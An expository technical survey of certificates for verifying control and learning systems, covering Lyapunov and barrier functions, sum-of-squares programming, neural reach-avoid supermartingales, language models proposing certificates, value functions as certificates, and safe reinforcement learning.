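For a long time, certificates came mainly from physical insight. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes Lyapunov functions as usually hand-crafted energy functions. Take a pendulum with angle θ, speed ω and friction b > 0, in units that give dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −sin θ − bω. Its energy is V = ½ω² + 1 − cos θ, which changes at the rate

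ω(−sin θ − bω) + ω sin θ = −bω².

The gravity terms cancel and only friction remains, so V never rises.

The proof is this short because V is the system's physical energy. If a neural network now drives a motor with force u(θ, ω), the energy changes at the rate −bω² + ωu. Whether the energy still falls depends on the network's output at every state, and no physical law guarantees that it does.

Theorems guarantee that large classes of stable systems have a Lyapunov function, but they don't show how to find one. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) note in *Global Lyapunov functions* that, 130 years after Lyapunov, systematic methods for constructing one that is valid over the whole state space exist only for a few special cases.

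### Sums of squares

For polynomial systems, a computer can search for the certificate. The engineer fixes the certificate's degree and leaves its coefficients unknown. Each condition then requires some polynomial that is linear in those coefficients to be nonnegative. The noise w adds no difficulty, because averaging replaces each power of w with its known mean.

Deciding whether a polynomial in several variables is ever negative is hard in general. *Sum-of-squares programming* instead tests a stronger property, that the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials. For example,

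x⁴ + 2x³ + 3x² + 2x + 2 = (x² + x + 1)² + 1,

which clearly cannot be negative. To find such a form automatically, the solver lists the monomials z = (1, x, x²) and writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric matrix. Matching coefficients on the two sides gives linear equations for the entries of Q. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some solution Q is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v, including vectors that do not have the form (1, x, x²).

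This makes the set of acceptable combinations of Q and certificate coefficients convex, because the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite and the average of two solutions of linear equations is also a solution. The problem is therefore convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum. Prajna and colleagues computed their polynomial barrier certificates this way.

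A small stochastic example shows all the parts. At each step, chance multiplies the state x by 1.3 or by −0.3 with equal probability, and the system fails if |x| reaches 10. Try B(x) = cx². Its average after one step is

c × (1.69 + 0.09)/2 × x² = 0.89cx²,

so B falls on average by 0.11cx², which is a square if c is positive. The condition on the unsafe set, cx² ≥ 1, has to hold only where x² ≥ 100. To express this restriction, the solver looks for a nonnegative multiplier s that makes

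cx² − 1 − s(x² − 100)

a sum of squares. Wherever x² ≥ 100, the last term subtracts something nonnegative, so cx² − 1 must itself be nonnegative there. With c = s = 0.01 the whole expression is zero, which counts as a sum of squares. From x = 1, the probability of ever failing is therefore at most B(1) = 1%.

A higher power would give a lower value at x = 1, but (x/10)⁴ grows by 43% per step on average, so it is not a certificate. The function |x/10|^2.55 is a certificate and lowers the bound to 0.28%, but it is not a polynomial. Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo showed in 2011 that this is true of the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, which does have the Lyapunov function ln(1 + x²) + y².

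The computation also grows quickly with the size of the system. On random polynomial systems of two to five equations, Alfarano and colleagues' sum-of-squares program ran for an average of 935 seconds, with a limit of 2,400 seconds. A neural policy usually makes the closed-loop system non-polynomial, so the method does not apply directly.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Neural networks can represent functions that low-degree polynomials cannot, and they can serve as certificates for systems that contain neural policies. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a policy π and a certificate V together. The system should reach a target without first entering the unsafe set, with probability at least p. Their certificate, a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, must satisfy four conditions:

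- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- E[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] ≤ V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0, at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

Their theorem states that if such a V exists, the system achieves this from every starting state, with no time limit. The proof applies the earlier safety and arrival arguments to a single function. It follows V along a run and freezes the value at 0 if the system reaches the target first, or at 1/(1 − p) if V reaches that level first. By Ville's inequality, the second outcome has probability at most 1 − p. Because of the steady drop of ε, one of the two outcomes occurs within 1/ε steps on average. The system therefore reaches the target first with probability at least p.

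The function B = (1 − p)V puts V on the usual barrier scale. B is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at most 1 − p at the start, and its expected drop is (1 − p)ε. For p = 99%, V must rise from 1 to 100 before a failure, and B from 0.01 to 1.

Žikelić and colleagues observe that the definition reduces to that of a stochastic barrier certificate when there is no target and ε = 0. Without a target, ε has to be zero in their setting because V cannot decrease on average from the state where it is lowest. But their verifier can only confirm a strict decrease, so in practice the method certifies runs that end at a target, and the guarantee does not cover what happens after they reach it.

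### The learner-verifier loop

The algorithm alternates between a *learner*, which proposes a certificate, and a *verifier*, which proves it or returns counterexamples.

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a first policy, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.
2. The program lays a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ, called the *mesh*, of some grid point. Grid points in the starting set, in the unsafe set and outside the target form three training lists.
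3. The learner trains V on these lists, and usually adjusts π as well.
4. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
5. If they all hold, the loop ends with a proof. Otherwise the verifier adds the points where it found violations to the lists, the program refines the grid, and the loop returns to step 3. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

An output layer that only produces positive numbers takes care of the first condition. The learner trains the other three by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the current networks violate them:

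- for starting states, the largest amount by which V exceeds 1 on the list;
- for unsafe states, the largest amount by which V falls short of 1/(1 − p);
- for the expected decrease, the average over the list of max(0, m(x) − V(x) + τK), where m(x) is the mean of V over a sample of possible next states and τK is a safety margin.

Another loss term penalises large Lipschitz constants, because these would require a finer grid. The certificate is a separate network trained from scratch, even though many reinforcement learning methods already train a value function that predicts future reward.

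Low training loss does not prove that V is a valid certificate, because training uses only a finite list of states and a sample of the noise. Verification requires an upper bound on the true average of V after one step. To compute it, the verifier divides the possible noise into cells, bounds V within each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. It bounds V using interval arithmetic, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. The same method bounds V over entire cells of the state grid to check the conditions on starting and unsafe states.

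### From grid points to every state

The expected-decrease condition needs one more idea, because the verifier checks it only at grid points. At each relevant grid point y, it tests the stricter inequality

E[V(f(y, π(y), w))] < V(y) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1),

where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy.

To see why this is enough, take any state x and a grid point y within τ of it. The policy's actions at x and y differ by at most L_π τ, so state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ. Under the same noise, the next states differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and the values of V there by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The current value V(x) may also be lower than V(y), by at most L_V τ. These two bounds on V add up to τK, so if V falls by more than τK on average from y, it also falls on average from x. The grid is finite, so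 the smallest margin over its points is positive and serves as ε.

Suppose L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, so K = 40. If V falls by 0.2 per step on average at every grid point, the mesh must be below 0.005. A square with sides of length 2 then needs about 160,000 points, and the count grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The proof depends on the user supplying a correct value for L_f. The program computes upper bounds on L_V and L_π. If these bounds are loose, the proof remains valid but the grid has to be finer than necessary.

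### Three small tasks in 2022

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a two-variable linear system with limited control force, a noisy inverted pendulum, and a task in which an agent must pass two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. The researchers tried several values of p and reported the highest one the verifier could prove.

For comparison, they used an older type of certificate, the *ranking supermartingale*, which proves only that the system reaches the target. They trained it without regard to safety and then computed a safety bound from its lowest value on the unsafe set. In a second experiment, they started from poor policies that had received only 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100. They first trained only the certificate, keeping these policies fixed, and then trained both.

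| Task | Ranking supermartingale | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Poor policy, kept fixed | Poor policy, trained with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 83.4% | 93.3% | no proof | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | no proof | no proof |
| Collision avoidance | no proof | 90.4% | no proof | 80.9% |

Training for safety and arrival together clearly helped, most of all on the pendulum. But a certified success rate of 90% to 93% still allows one failure in every ten to fifteen runs, far too many for most safety-critical uses.

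The second experiment suggests that it is easier to train a policy that can be certified than to certify whatever policy reinforcement learning produces. It doesn't prove that the fixed policies were unsafe, because "unknown" may also mean that the search failed. On the two-variable system, the poor starting policy ended with a higher certified probability than the good one, which shows how much the result depends on the search. Joint training also failed on the pendulum, so the loop still needs a reasonable starting policy.

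### Logarithmic certificates

The threshold 1/(1 − p) is one reason the probabilities are modest, because a higher threshold raises the minimum L_V, and a larger L_V requires a finer grid. If the starting set and the unsafe set are a distance d apart, V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) over that distance, so L_V is at least (1/(1 − p) − 1)/d. For d = 1, this minimum is 9 when p is 90% and 999,999 when p is 99.9999%.

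Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The new V is at most 0 at the start and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set. For d = 1, this lowers the minimum L_V to 2.3 at 90% and to 13.8 at 99.9999%. The expected-decrease condition becomes

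log E[exp(V(xₖ₊₁)) | xₖ = x] ≤ V(x) − ε,

which ensures that exp(V) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale. The left side is never smaller than the plain average of V, so this condition is harder to satisfy than a plain expected decrease in V would be. In practice, Badings and colleagues found that the lower threshold more than makes up for it.

The logarithmic scale also improves the grid check. For an ordinary certificate, the verifier subtracts the same slack everywhere, large enough for the steepest part of the function. On the logarithmic scale, it multiplies by e^(−τK) instead, so the slack is proportional to the certificate's value at each point. In one of the paper's examples, p is 99.99% and exp(V) is about 148 at some grid point. With a mesh of τ = 0.001 and K = 20, the old check would require the next value to average below −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function.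 The new check requires an average below 145.5. For the old check to match this, the grid would have to be more than 60 times finer in each dimension, which for two variables means over 3,600 times as many points.

Badings and colleagues also tighten the Lipschitz constants. The simplest bound for a network multiplies the largest magnification of each layer, as if the most magnified output of one layer always fed the most sensitive input of the next. By weighting each unit according to its effect on later layers, and by using the fact that common activation functions are partly linear, they reduce the bound for a small example network from 10 to 4. Their verifier also refines the grid only around points where a finer grid could make the proof succeed. If a condition is false at a point, it sends that point to the learner. With these changes they could consistently certify success probabilities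 as high as 99.9999%, or at most one failure in a million runs, compared with about one in thirty for the best result of 2022 (96.7%).

### Continuous time and other properties

These methods treat time as a series of steps, but Neustroev and colleagues train neural certificates for systems that change continuously. For one variable, the condition is B′f + ½g²B″ ≤ 0. For several variables, it uses the gradient and second derivatives of B. The formula gives the expected rate of change directly, so the verifier does not have to average over possible next states. However, the certificate must have second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks like those of Žikelić and colleagues because they are piecewise linear with kinks. The verifier must also bound the curvature of a smooth network over whole regions.

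Abate places all this work in a wider programme of "neural proofs". A neural proof consists of a proof rule, which is a theorem giving conditions on a function that establish a given property, and a neural network that meets those conditions. Given a rule for a new property, researchers can reuse the same loop with a different loss function. Rules based on supermartingales already exist for termination of randomised programs, repeated return to a region, and more complicated requirements over time. Abate writes that the field still lacks, among other things, scalable verification and well-maintained software.

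### Certificates proposed by language models

A certificate can come from any source, as long as someone checks it afterwards. Language models are therefore well suited to the search, since they often make good guesses but give no guarantee. Studies of this approach have so far dealt with systems without noise.

Alfarano and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to translate a system's equations into a Lyapunov function. Nobody can compute Lyapunov functions for a large random collection of systems, so they created the training data backwards, choosing a function V first and then building a system for which it is a Lyapunov function. The system's motion can be any mixture of movement straight down the slope of V, which lowers V, and movement along its level curves, which leaves V unchanged.

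For V = x² + y², one such mixture is dx/dt = −x³ − xy, dy/dt = x² − y. Along its trajectories, V changes at the rate −2x⁴ − 2y² because the terms containing x²y cancel. This cancellation is not obvious from the equations alone, and the researchers simplified the equations to remove other traces of how they had built the system.

A model trained on a million such polynomial systems solved 99% of new ones built the same way. It also solved 73% of random polynomial systems that a sum-of-squares program had solved, which suggests it had learned more than how to reverse the construction. Adding just 300 solved examples of a related, easier problem to the training set raised this to 83%.

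The hardest test used random systems of unknown stability, after a simple check had removed the clearly unstable ones. The best models found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% of polynomial systems with two or three equations, compared with 1.1% for sum-of-squares. They found them for 12.7% of non-polynomial systems, compared with 3.5% for the best earlier neural tool. These percentages are hard to interpret because many of the unsolved systems may be unstable and so have no Lyapunov function.

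Alfarano and colleagues also gave 75 problems to 25 master's students, who solved 9.3% of them, while the model solved 84% of problems of that kind. But each student had only half an hour for three problems, so the students' score is weak evidence of what an expert could do with more time.

General-purpose language models can also serve as the learner in the learner-verifier loop, without special training. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with up to eight variables, 68 of which also need a controller. From a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 produced valid barrier certificates for 41 systems. When the researchers added similar solved examples and returned the verifier's counterexamples to the model, it solved 90. ChatGPT-4o improved from 17 to 46.

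Language models are better at choosing the form of a function than its exact numbers, so *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a small model only to list terms, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The certificate is linear in the coefficients of these terms, as in sum-of-squares programming, so a convex program can fit them. On 600 generated systems, fitting the coefficients this way raised the number solved with the transformer of Alfarano and colleagues from 141 to 263. The full method, which also trains the model on solutions found by local search, solved 326. It also solved 92 of 109 systems from the control literature, compared with 68 for sum-of-squares. For one of these, it found x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², while the published polynomial has eight terms.

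Another approach is to search for formulas systematically. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) classifies transformers and reinforcement learning as local search and instead uses branch and bound, which discards whole families of formulas that provably cannot beat the best one found so far.

### Proofs, tolerances and samples

These success rates rest on checks of different strength. The weakest is a check at sampled states, which Taheri and colleagues use only as a filter before a formal check. They draw 5,000 points, 2,000 of them from the whole state space. If those 2,000 points are uniformly distributed and show no violation, one can be 95% confident that violations occupy at most 0.15% of the space. The system may still spend most of its time in that 0.15%, for example if the violations lie around the resting point. When Fu and colleagues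 fit coefficients, they normally leave out points within 0.3 of the resting point, and a separate routine has to check that area. Their acceptance test combines formal and numerical checks, so some of the functions they count as solutions may lack a complete proof.

Abate describes work that drops the formal verifier and uses statistical theory to derive a bound from the training samples. This approach scales better and needs no explicit model of the system, but its guarantee is weaker. The bound holds only with a stated confidence, because the samples could be unrepresentative.

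Many formal checks use an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for a state that violates a condition. If the solver shows that no such state exists, it has proved the condition. Some solvers can also return "δ-sat", which means they found a violation only of a slightly loosened condition. This result neither proves nor refutes the original condition. Sum-of-squares solvers have a similar weakness because they calculate with rounded numbers and may satisfy their equations only approximately.

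*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five earlier methods on the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle. The methods certified 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed a check of the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four had ended in "δ-sat" and four had failed a stricter sum-of-squares check.

Their own method uses the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to propose certificates. It accepts a certificate only if an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies every condition exactly. In one example with two variables, the model proposed a controller and the barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂², which in their convention is positive on the safe side. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The language model then wrote a Lean proof that the barrier rises at a rate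 of at least 0.3 everywhere on its boundary, which Lean accepted on the third attempt.

The method certified 81 of 105 systems, 63 of them on the first attempt. It also solved eight of the ten problems that Taheri and colleagues could not, but it used a newer language model, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the proof method. There is clearer evidence that combining the two kinds of proof helps. Of the 81 certificates, SMT solvers alone could prove 59 and Lean alone could prove 64. The 22 that SMT solvers could not prove were all for non-polynomial systems.

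## Can a learned value function serve as the certificate?

Many reinforcement learning methods already train a *value function*, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from each state onwards. A certificate also summarizes the future from each state in one number, so the value function might serve as the certificate, making a separate search unnecessary.

### The tightest certificate

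For a fixed policy, the tightest barrier certificate is p(x), the true probability of ever failing from state x. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proves this for discrete-time systems with independent noise.

The proof uses the fact that, for any valid certificate B and safe state x, B(x) is at least the average of B one step later. In that average, B is at least 1 where the next state is unsafe, and we can apply the same bound again where it is safe. After N applications, B(x) is at least the probability of failing within N steps plus a nonnegative remainder. As N grows, that probability rises to p(x), so B(x) ≥ p(x).

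A certificate exists, because p is itself one. This also holds over a finite horizon if the state includes the number of steps left. The difficulty is computing p.

Solving the equation "p equals its own average one step later" may not give p, because the equation can have other solutions, including the useless constant 1. An estimate of p is not a valid certificate if it is below the true value at even one state, and it can also fail by being too high. For the walker on the unbounded line, p(x) = 1.5^(x−20). Suppose an estimate is exact except at height 1, where it is 1% too high. From height 0, its average after one step is 0.6% above its present value, so the condition fails.

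### Discounted values

Most value functions count later rewards for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the value of state x is

V(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₖ is the reward at step k. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*: V(x) equals the reward now plus γ times the average value one step later.

If the only reward is 1 at the moment of failure and γ = 1, then V is exactly p. With γ below 1, V is no longer a barrier certificate, because its expected value increases while the system is safe. The system receives no reward during that time, so V(x) = γE[V(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x], and the expected value one step later is V(x)/γ, higher than V(x). For the walker with γ = 0.99, the discounted value at height 0 is 0.012%, less than half the true failure probability of 0.030%.

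Discounting errs on the safe side when the reward marks success instead. Suppose the agent earns 1 on reaching a target, and the run ends there or at failure. V is then at most the probability of arriving safely. Xue shows that any bounded function v is a lower bound on this probability if it satisfies three conditions:

- v(x) ≤ γE[v(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] at every safe state outside the target;
- v(x) ≤ 1 in the target;
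- v(x) ≤ 0 at every unsafe state.

The exact discounted value satisfies all three conditions with equality, so it is a certificate for arriving safely. As γ approaches 1, the bound approaches the true probability.

V satisfies the first condition with equality, so errors in a learned value can violate it. Subtracting a constant c from the learned value creates slack of (1 − γ)c, because it lowers the left side of the condition by c and the right side by only γc. If the learned value is within δ of V at every state, its errors use up at most (1 + γ)δ of that slack. All three conditions then hold if c = δ(1 + γ)/(1 − γ). The certified probability is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below V, which is two percentage points when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001.

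*Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows how much the choice of γ matters, although its certificates are polynomials from sum-of-squares programming, not learned values. In one two-variable example, simulation put the success probability from the worst starting state at about 84%. With γ = 0.9, the program could not certify even 70% with a polynomial of any degree, but with γ = 0.9999 and degree 16, it certified 83%. Without noise, reaching the target takes about 80 steps, and 0.9^80 is only 0.0002, so the discounted value at γ = 0.9 is far below the true probability.

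Moving γ closer to 1 makes the certificate more sensitive to errors in the learned value function. At γ = 0.9999, errors of 0.0001 could lower the certified probability by up to 2, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1. The designer needs a γ high enough for the length of the task and a value function accurate enough for that γ.

### A certificate for tasks that never end

Many tasks have no final target. A server, for example, should answer every request for as long as it runs. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) derives certificates for such tasks from value functions. Its theorem covers *ω-regular properties*, which are requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can track.

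Each of these properties breaks down into one or more pairs of sets (A, B), called *Streett pairs*. For each pair, if the system visits A infinitely often, it must also visit B infinitely often. Suppose the server takes one request at a time, and its state records whether a request is waiting. Let A be the states with a waiting request and B the states without one. A run violates the requirement only if some request waits forever.

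The certificate for a pair is a nonnegative function W, a *Streett supermartingale*. Its conditions have to hold on a set I in which the system starts and which it never leaves:

- at states in A but not in B, W falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average;
- at states in neither set, W does not rise on average;
- at states in B, W may do anything.

W can fall by at most its current value in total between visits to B. Starting from a state x outside B, the system therefore visits A at most W(x)/ε times on average before it next reaches B, so the probability that it visits A infinitely often without returning to B is zero.

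To obtain W from a value function, Abate and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a set U. This set contains B and the *quiet states*, from which the system will never visit A or B again. Their theorem has three hypotheses about the policy:

- the system starts in I and never leaves it;
- from every state in I, it reaches U with probability 1;
- from every state of I that is in A but not in B, it reaches U within H steps on average, for some fixed H.

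Then W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is a valid certificate for the pair.

The proof is short. The agent earns at most 1 per step, so V is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and W is never negative. Outside U there is no immediate reward, so V(x) is γ times the average value one step later. V therefore rises on average by (1 − γ) times that average value, and W falls by the same amount. The average value one step later cannot be too small, because the system is on its way to a reward of at least 1. If it reaches U after T steps from x, that reward is worth γ^(T−1) one step after x. T is random with mean at most H, and γ^(T−1) is a convex function of T, so its average is at least γ^(H−1). W therefore falls by at least

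ε = (1 − γ)γ^(H−1)

at every state in A but not in B. At other states outside U the fall may be smaller, but it is still positive. In the quiet states, the agent earns 1 forever, so W stays at 0.

This theorem assumes that the policy already satisfies the property. The second hypothesis is equivalent to satisfying it with probability 1 from every state in I, and the third requires more. The theorem therefore cannot show that an untested policy works, but it does show where to look for a proof if the policy works. Abate and colleagues point out that a verifier can check the conditions on W directly. If the conditions hold, the guarantee is valid wherever W came from. A failed check is harder to interpret, because the policy may violate the property, the expected waiting time may be unbounded, or the value function may be inaccurate.

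The guarantee is also all or nothing. Unlike a barrier certificate, W cannot prove that a policy succeeds with probability 99%.

### Two rewards and a grid world

A value function trained on the agent's task reward generally cannot serve as the certificate. The designer has to evaluate the finished policy again with the reward described above, once for each Streett pair. This requires knowing the quiet states, which depend on the policy's entire future behaviour, and Abate and colleagues consider computing them generally unrealistic. The server has no quiet states, because every state is in A or B, so this difficulty does not arise there.

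Their second design needs only the specification. The agent earns a positive reward b in B and pays a penalty a at states in A but not in B. Other states carry no reward, and the discount does not apply there. In place of the last two hypotheses, the theorem now requires that from every state in I, the system makes at most H visits to A on average before reaching B. This also covers runs that never reach B, provided they visit A few enough times. The reward must be large enough to outweigh the penalties on the way to it:

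b/a ≥ (γ^(−(H+1)) − 1)/(1 − γ).

The certificate is then b/(1 − γ) − V, and it falls by at least aγ^H per visit to A outside B. But standard convergence results for learning value functions rely on discounting at every step. Abate and colleagues leave open how well learning works with the partial discount.

The theorems were tested on a 20-by-20 grid with walls and holes, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. There were eight specifications, such as "reach zone b and never enter a hole" and "visit zone b infinitely often". Each was tested with two policies, one that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that did not. The certificate conditions held for all eight satisfying policies and failed for the other eight, whose success probabilities ranged from 2% to 83%. PRISM, an independent model checker, confirmed the classification.

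The researchers knew all the transition probabilities and computed V exactly by solving a system of linear equations, so no value function in these experiments was learned from experience. The results confirm that the theorems work as stated on finite systems, but they provide no evidence about learned value functions.

### How accurate the values must be

Abate and colleagues leave the effect of estimation error open, but a simple bound follows from the margin ε. Suppose the learned value is within δ of V at every state. It may be too low by δ at the current state, and its average one step later may be too high by δ. The learned value therefore falls by at least ε − 2δ on average, so a decrease is guaranteed only if δ is less than ε/2.

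The table shows what this means when the expected time to reach U is up to 100 steps.

| γ | Largest possible value | Margin ε | Permitted error ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.000003 | 0.0000015 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0018 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.00045 |

The margin is largest at γ = 1 − 1/H, which is 0.99 here. Even there, the learned value must be accurate to about one part in 54,000 of its range. If the expected time is 1,000 steps and γ is 0.999, this becomes one part in 5.4 million. The second reward design does not help. For H = 100, γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1, the margin is 0.37, but the reward must be at least 176, so values can reach 17,600.

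These margins are for the worst case, in which the agent earns a single reward and then leaves U for a long time. If it stays in U forever, the value on arrival is 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, and the margin grows to γ^(H−1). Abate and colleagues give the example of a system that halves its state at every step, apart from a small disturbance. Starting from 100, it settles between −1 and 1 within seven steps. At γ = 0.99 the margin is 0.94, so the decrease condition still holds with errors of up to 0.47.

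Some states have no margin. In the quiet states of the first design, W should stay exactly constant, so any error that varies from state to state can make W rise. A designer who knows these states can set W to 0 there by hand. In the second design, the same problem affects every state outside A and B.

Training normally minimises an average, usually of the squared error over the states the agent visits, so it does not control the error at every state. Suppose a value function for a million equally weighted states is exact at all but one, where it is too high by 1. The root-mean-square error is 0.001, which is below the permitted 0.0018, but the error at that one state is more than 500 times that limit. States that the agent rarely visits add little to the average and supply little data, so large errors there are likely and hard to notice.

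Sampling alone would also take a lot of computation. If the discounted reward has a standard deviation of 10 across runs, it takes about 29 million runs from a single state to reduce the standard error to 0.0018.

Even a perfect value function can take a lot of computation to verify on a continuous system. In the earlier grid example, verifying a drop of 0.2 per step required about 160,000 grid points. With the same Lipschitz constants, a drop of 0.0037 would require about 470 million. A learned value function is therefore better used as a first guess for the learner-verifier loop, which can retrain it wherever the check fails. According to Abate and colleagues, how to turn a failed guess into a valid certificate is still an open question.

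### Which true guarantees have a certificate

Researchers call a type of certificate *complete* for a class of properties if a certificate of that type exists whenever a property in the class holds. Barrier certificates are complete for safety, because p is always available as one. When a type is known to be complete, a failed search for a certificate is stronger evidence that the property doesn't hold.

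Reaching a target safely is harder to certify, because a system may never reach the target or fail. If a robot stands still in a safe state, v = 1 satisfies the undiscounted condition v(x) ≤ E[v(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x] there, although the robot never reaches the target. With a discount factor γ below 1, the condition becomes v ≤ γv, which forces v to be at most 0. The discounted conditions are therefore sound, and Xue proves that a certificate exists whenever the true probability is strictly above the one to be certified. The undiscounted conditions also work if the system is certain to reach the target or fail eventually, as it is with Gaussian noise in a bounded safe region.

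Such a certificate may be discontinuous, whereas polynomials and the usual neural networks are continuous. Xue's 2026 paper proves that, for bounded regions and under a condition on the noise, continuous and polynomial certificates also exist. The proof approximates the discontinuous function from below by a continuous one and subtracts a constant to allow for the error. The approximation may still be poor on a very small set of states, so the noise must be spread out enough to make landing in any such set unlikely. For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares programming can find a polynomial certificate if the degree is high enough, but the theorem gives no bound on the degree needed.

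For ω-regular properties, Henzinger and colleagues had a certificate that could prove probabilities below 1, but they did not show that it was complete. In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) describe a casino that no earlier certificate of this kind can handle if it assigns one number to each state. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. The casino lends without limit, but while the gambler is in debt, the coin is biased so that the gambler wins, say, 45% of the time. The gambler is certain to end up in debt forever, but the expected time until the gambler first falls into debt is infinite.

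A Streett supermartingale cannot prove this, because its fixed drop ε would limit the expected number of solvent steps to W/ε. The value-function theorem does not apply either, since no finite H exists.

Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues divide the proof into three parts:

- A barrier certificate limits the probability of ever leaving some region I.
- A second barrier shows that from some set J inside I, the probability of ever returning to A is below a fixed number less than 1. The system cannot then alternate between J and A forever.
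- A third function shows that from anywhere in I, the system is certain to reach B or J, or to leave I.

In the casino, I contains every state and J is debt. With a 45% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who owes $1 has an 82% chance of ever getting out of debt, and the chance is lower for larger debts. The third part can use a function that equals the gambler's wealth plus one while the gambler is solvent and 0 in debt. If the bets are fair, this function stays level on average while the gambler is solvent and falls by 1 with probability one half at each bet. This proves that the gambler is certain to end up in debt, without requiring a bound on the expected time.

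With several Streett pairs, each pair needs its own second and third parts. If the states can be listed one by one, as in the casino, such a certificate exists for every ω-regular property that holds with probability 1. If the property holds with a lower probability, certificates exist for every bound below that probability. Whether the same is true for continuous state spaces, which most robots have, is still open. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues show that the answer depends on the third part, because a complete method for proving that a continuous system is certain to reach a given set would settle the question. Automating the search for these certificates is also future work.

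## What can be guaranteed while a policy is being learned?

The certificates described so far apply to a fixed policy. A learning agent changes its policy as it gathers experience, and it has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. A robot can therefore damage itself during training, before there is a finished policy to certify. Protecting it during training requires something else to stay fixed while the policy changes, such as the set of permitted actions or a limit on expected cost. The table compares four approaches.

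| Approach | Guarantee during learning | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Permit only actions that lower a Lyapunov function | The system reaches its target within a known number of steps, whatever the agent learns | The dynamics and the function |
| Learn the dynamics and enlarge a certified region | With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the region, however many updates follow | A safe starting policy, a Lyapunov function, valid error bounds and dynamics without noise |
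| Limit each policy update by its expected cost | The expected cost per episode stays within a budget after every update | A starting policy within the budget and exact cost estimates |
| Filter every action | The system stays in the safe region from the first action | A model, and a barrier function that always leaves an admissible action |

### Actions that all lower the same function

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fixed a Lyapunov function L in advance and gave the agent only actions that lower it. Suppose L is positive outside a target set T, and every permitted action taken outside T either leads into T or lowers L by at least Δ. Starting from x₀, the system then reaches T within L(x₀)/Δ steps, rounded up, because otherwise L would have fallen to zero outside T. Until then, L never exceeds its starting value, so the system stays out of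 any region where L is higher.

The proof holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, whether it is learning, exploring at random or following a bad policy. L is therefore a common certificate for every policy that uses only these actions.

One test system was a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth. The pendulum's energy is E = ½ω² + 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. A torque u changes E at the rate ωu. E is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. Once E reaches 2, the agent can switch off the motor and the pendulum will swing up to the balance point by itself, so L = 2 − E is a suitable Lyapunov function.

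Perkins and Barto built two controllers that raise the energy E, one at full torque and one at half, and let the agent choose between them every second. They compared this agent with three others that had more freedom. All the agents except the last switched off the motor when E reached 2.

| Controllers available to the agent | Success in first ten test runs | Longest test run | Final average time to balance |
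|---|---|---|---|
| Two that raise the energy | 100% | 35 s | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus constant torques | 96% | over 900 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torques only | 82% | over 900 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torques and a local balancing controller | 50% | over 900 s | 18.7 s |

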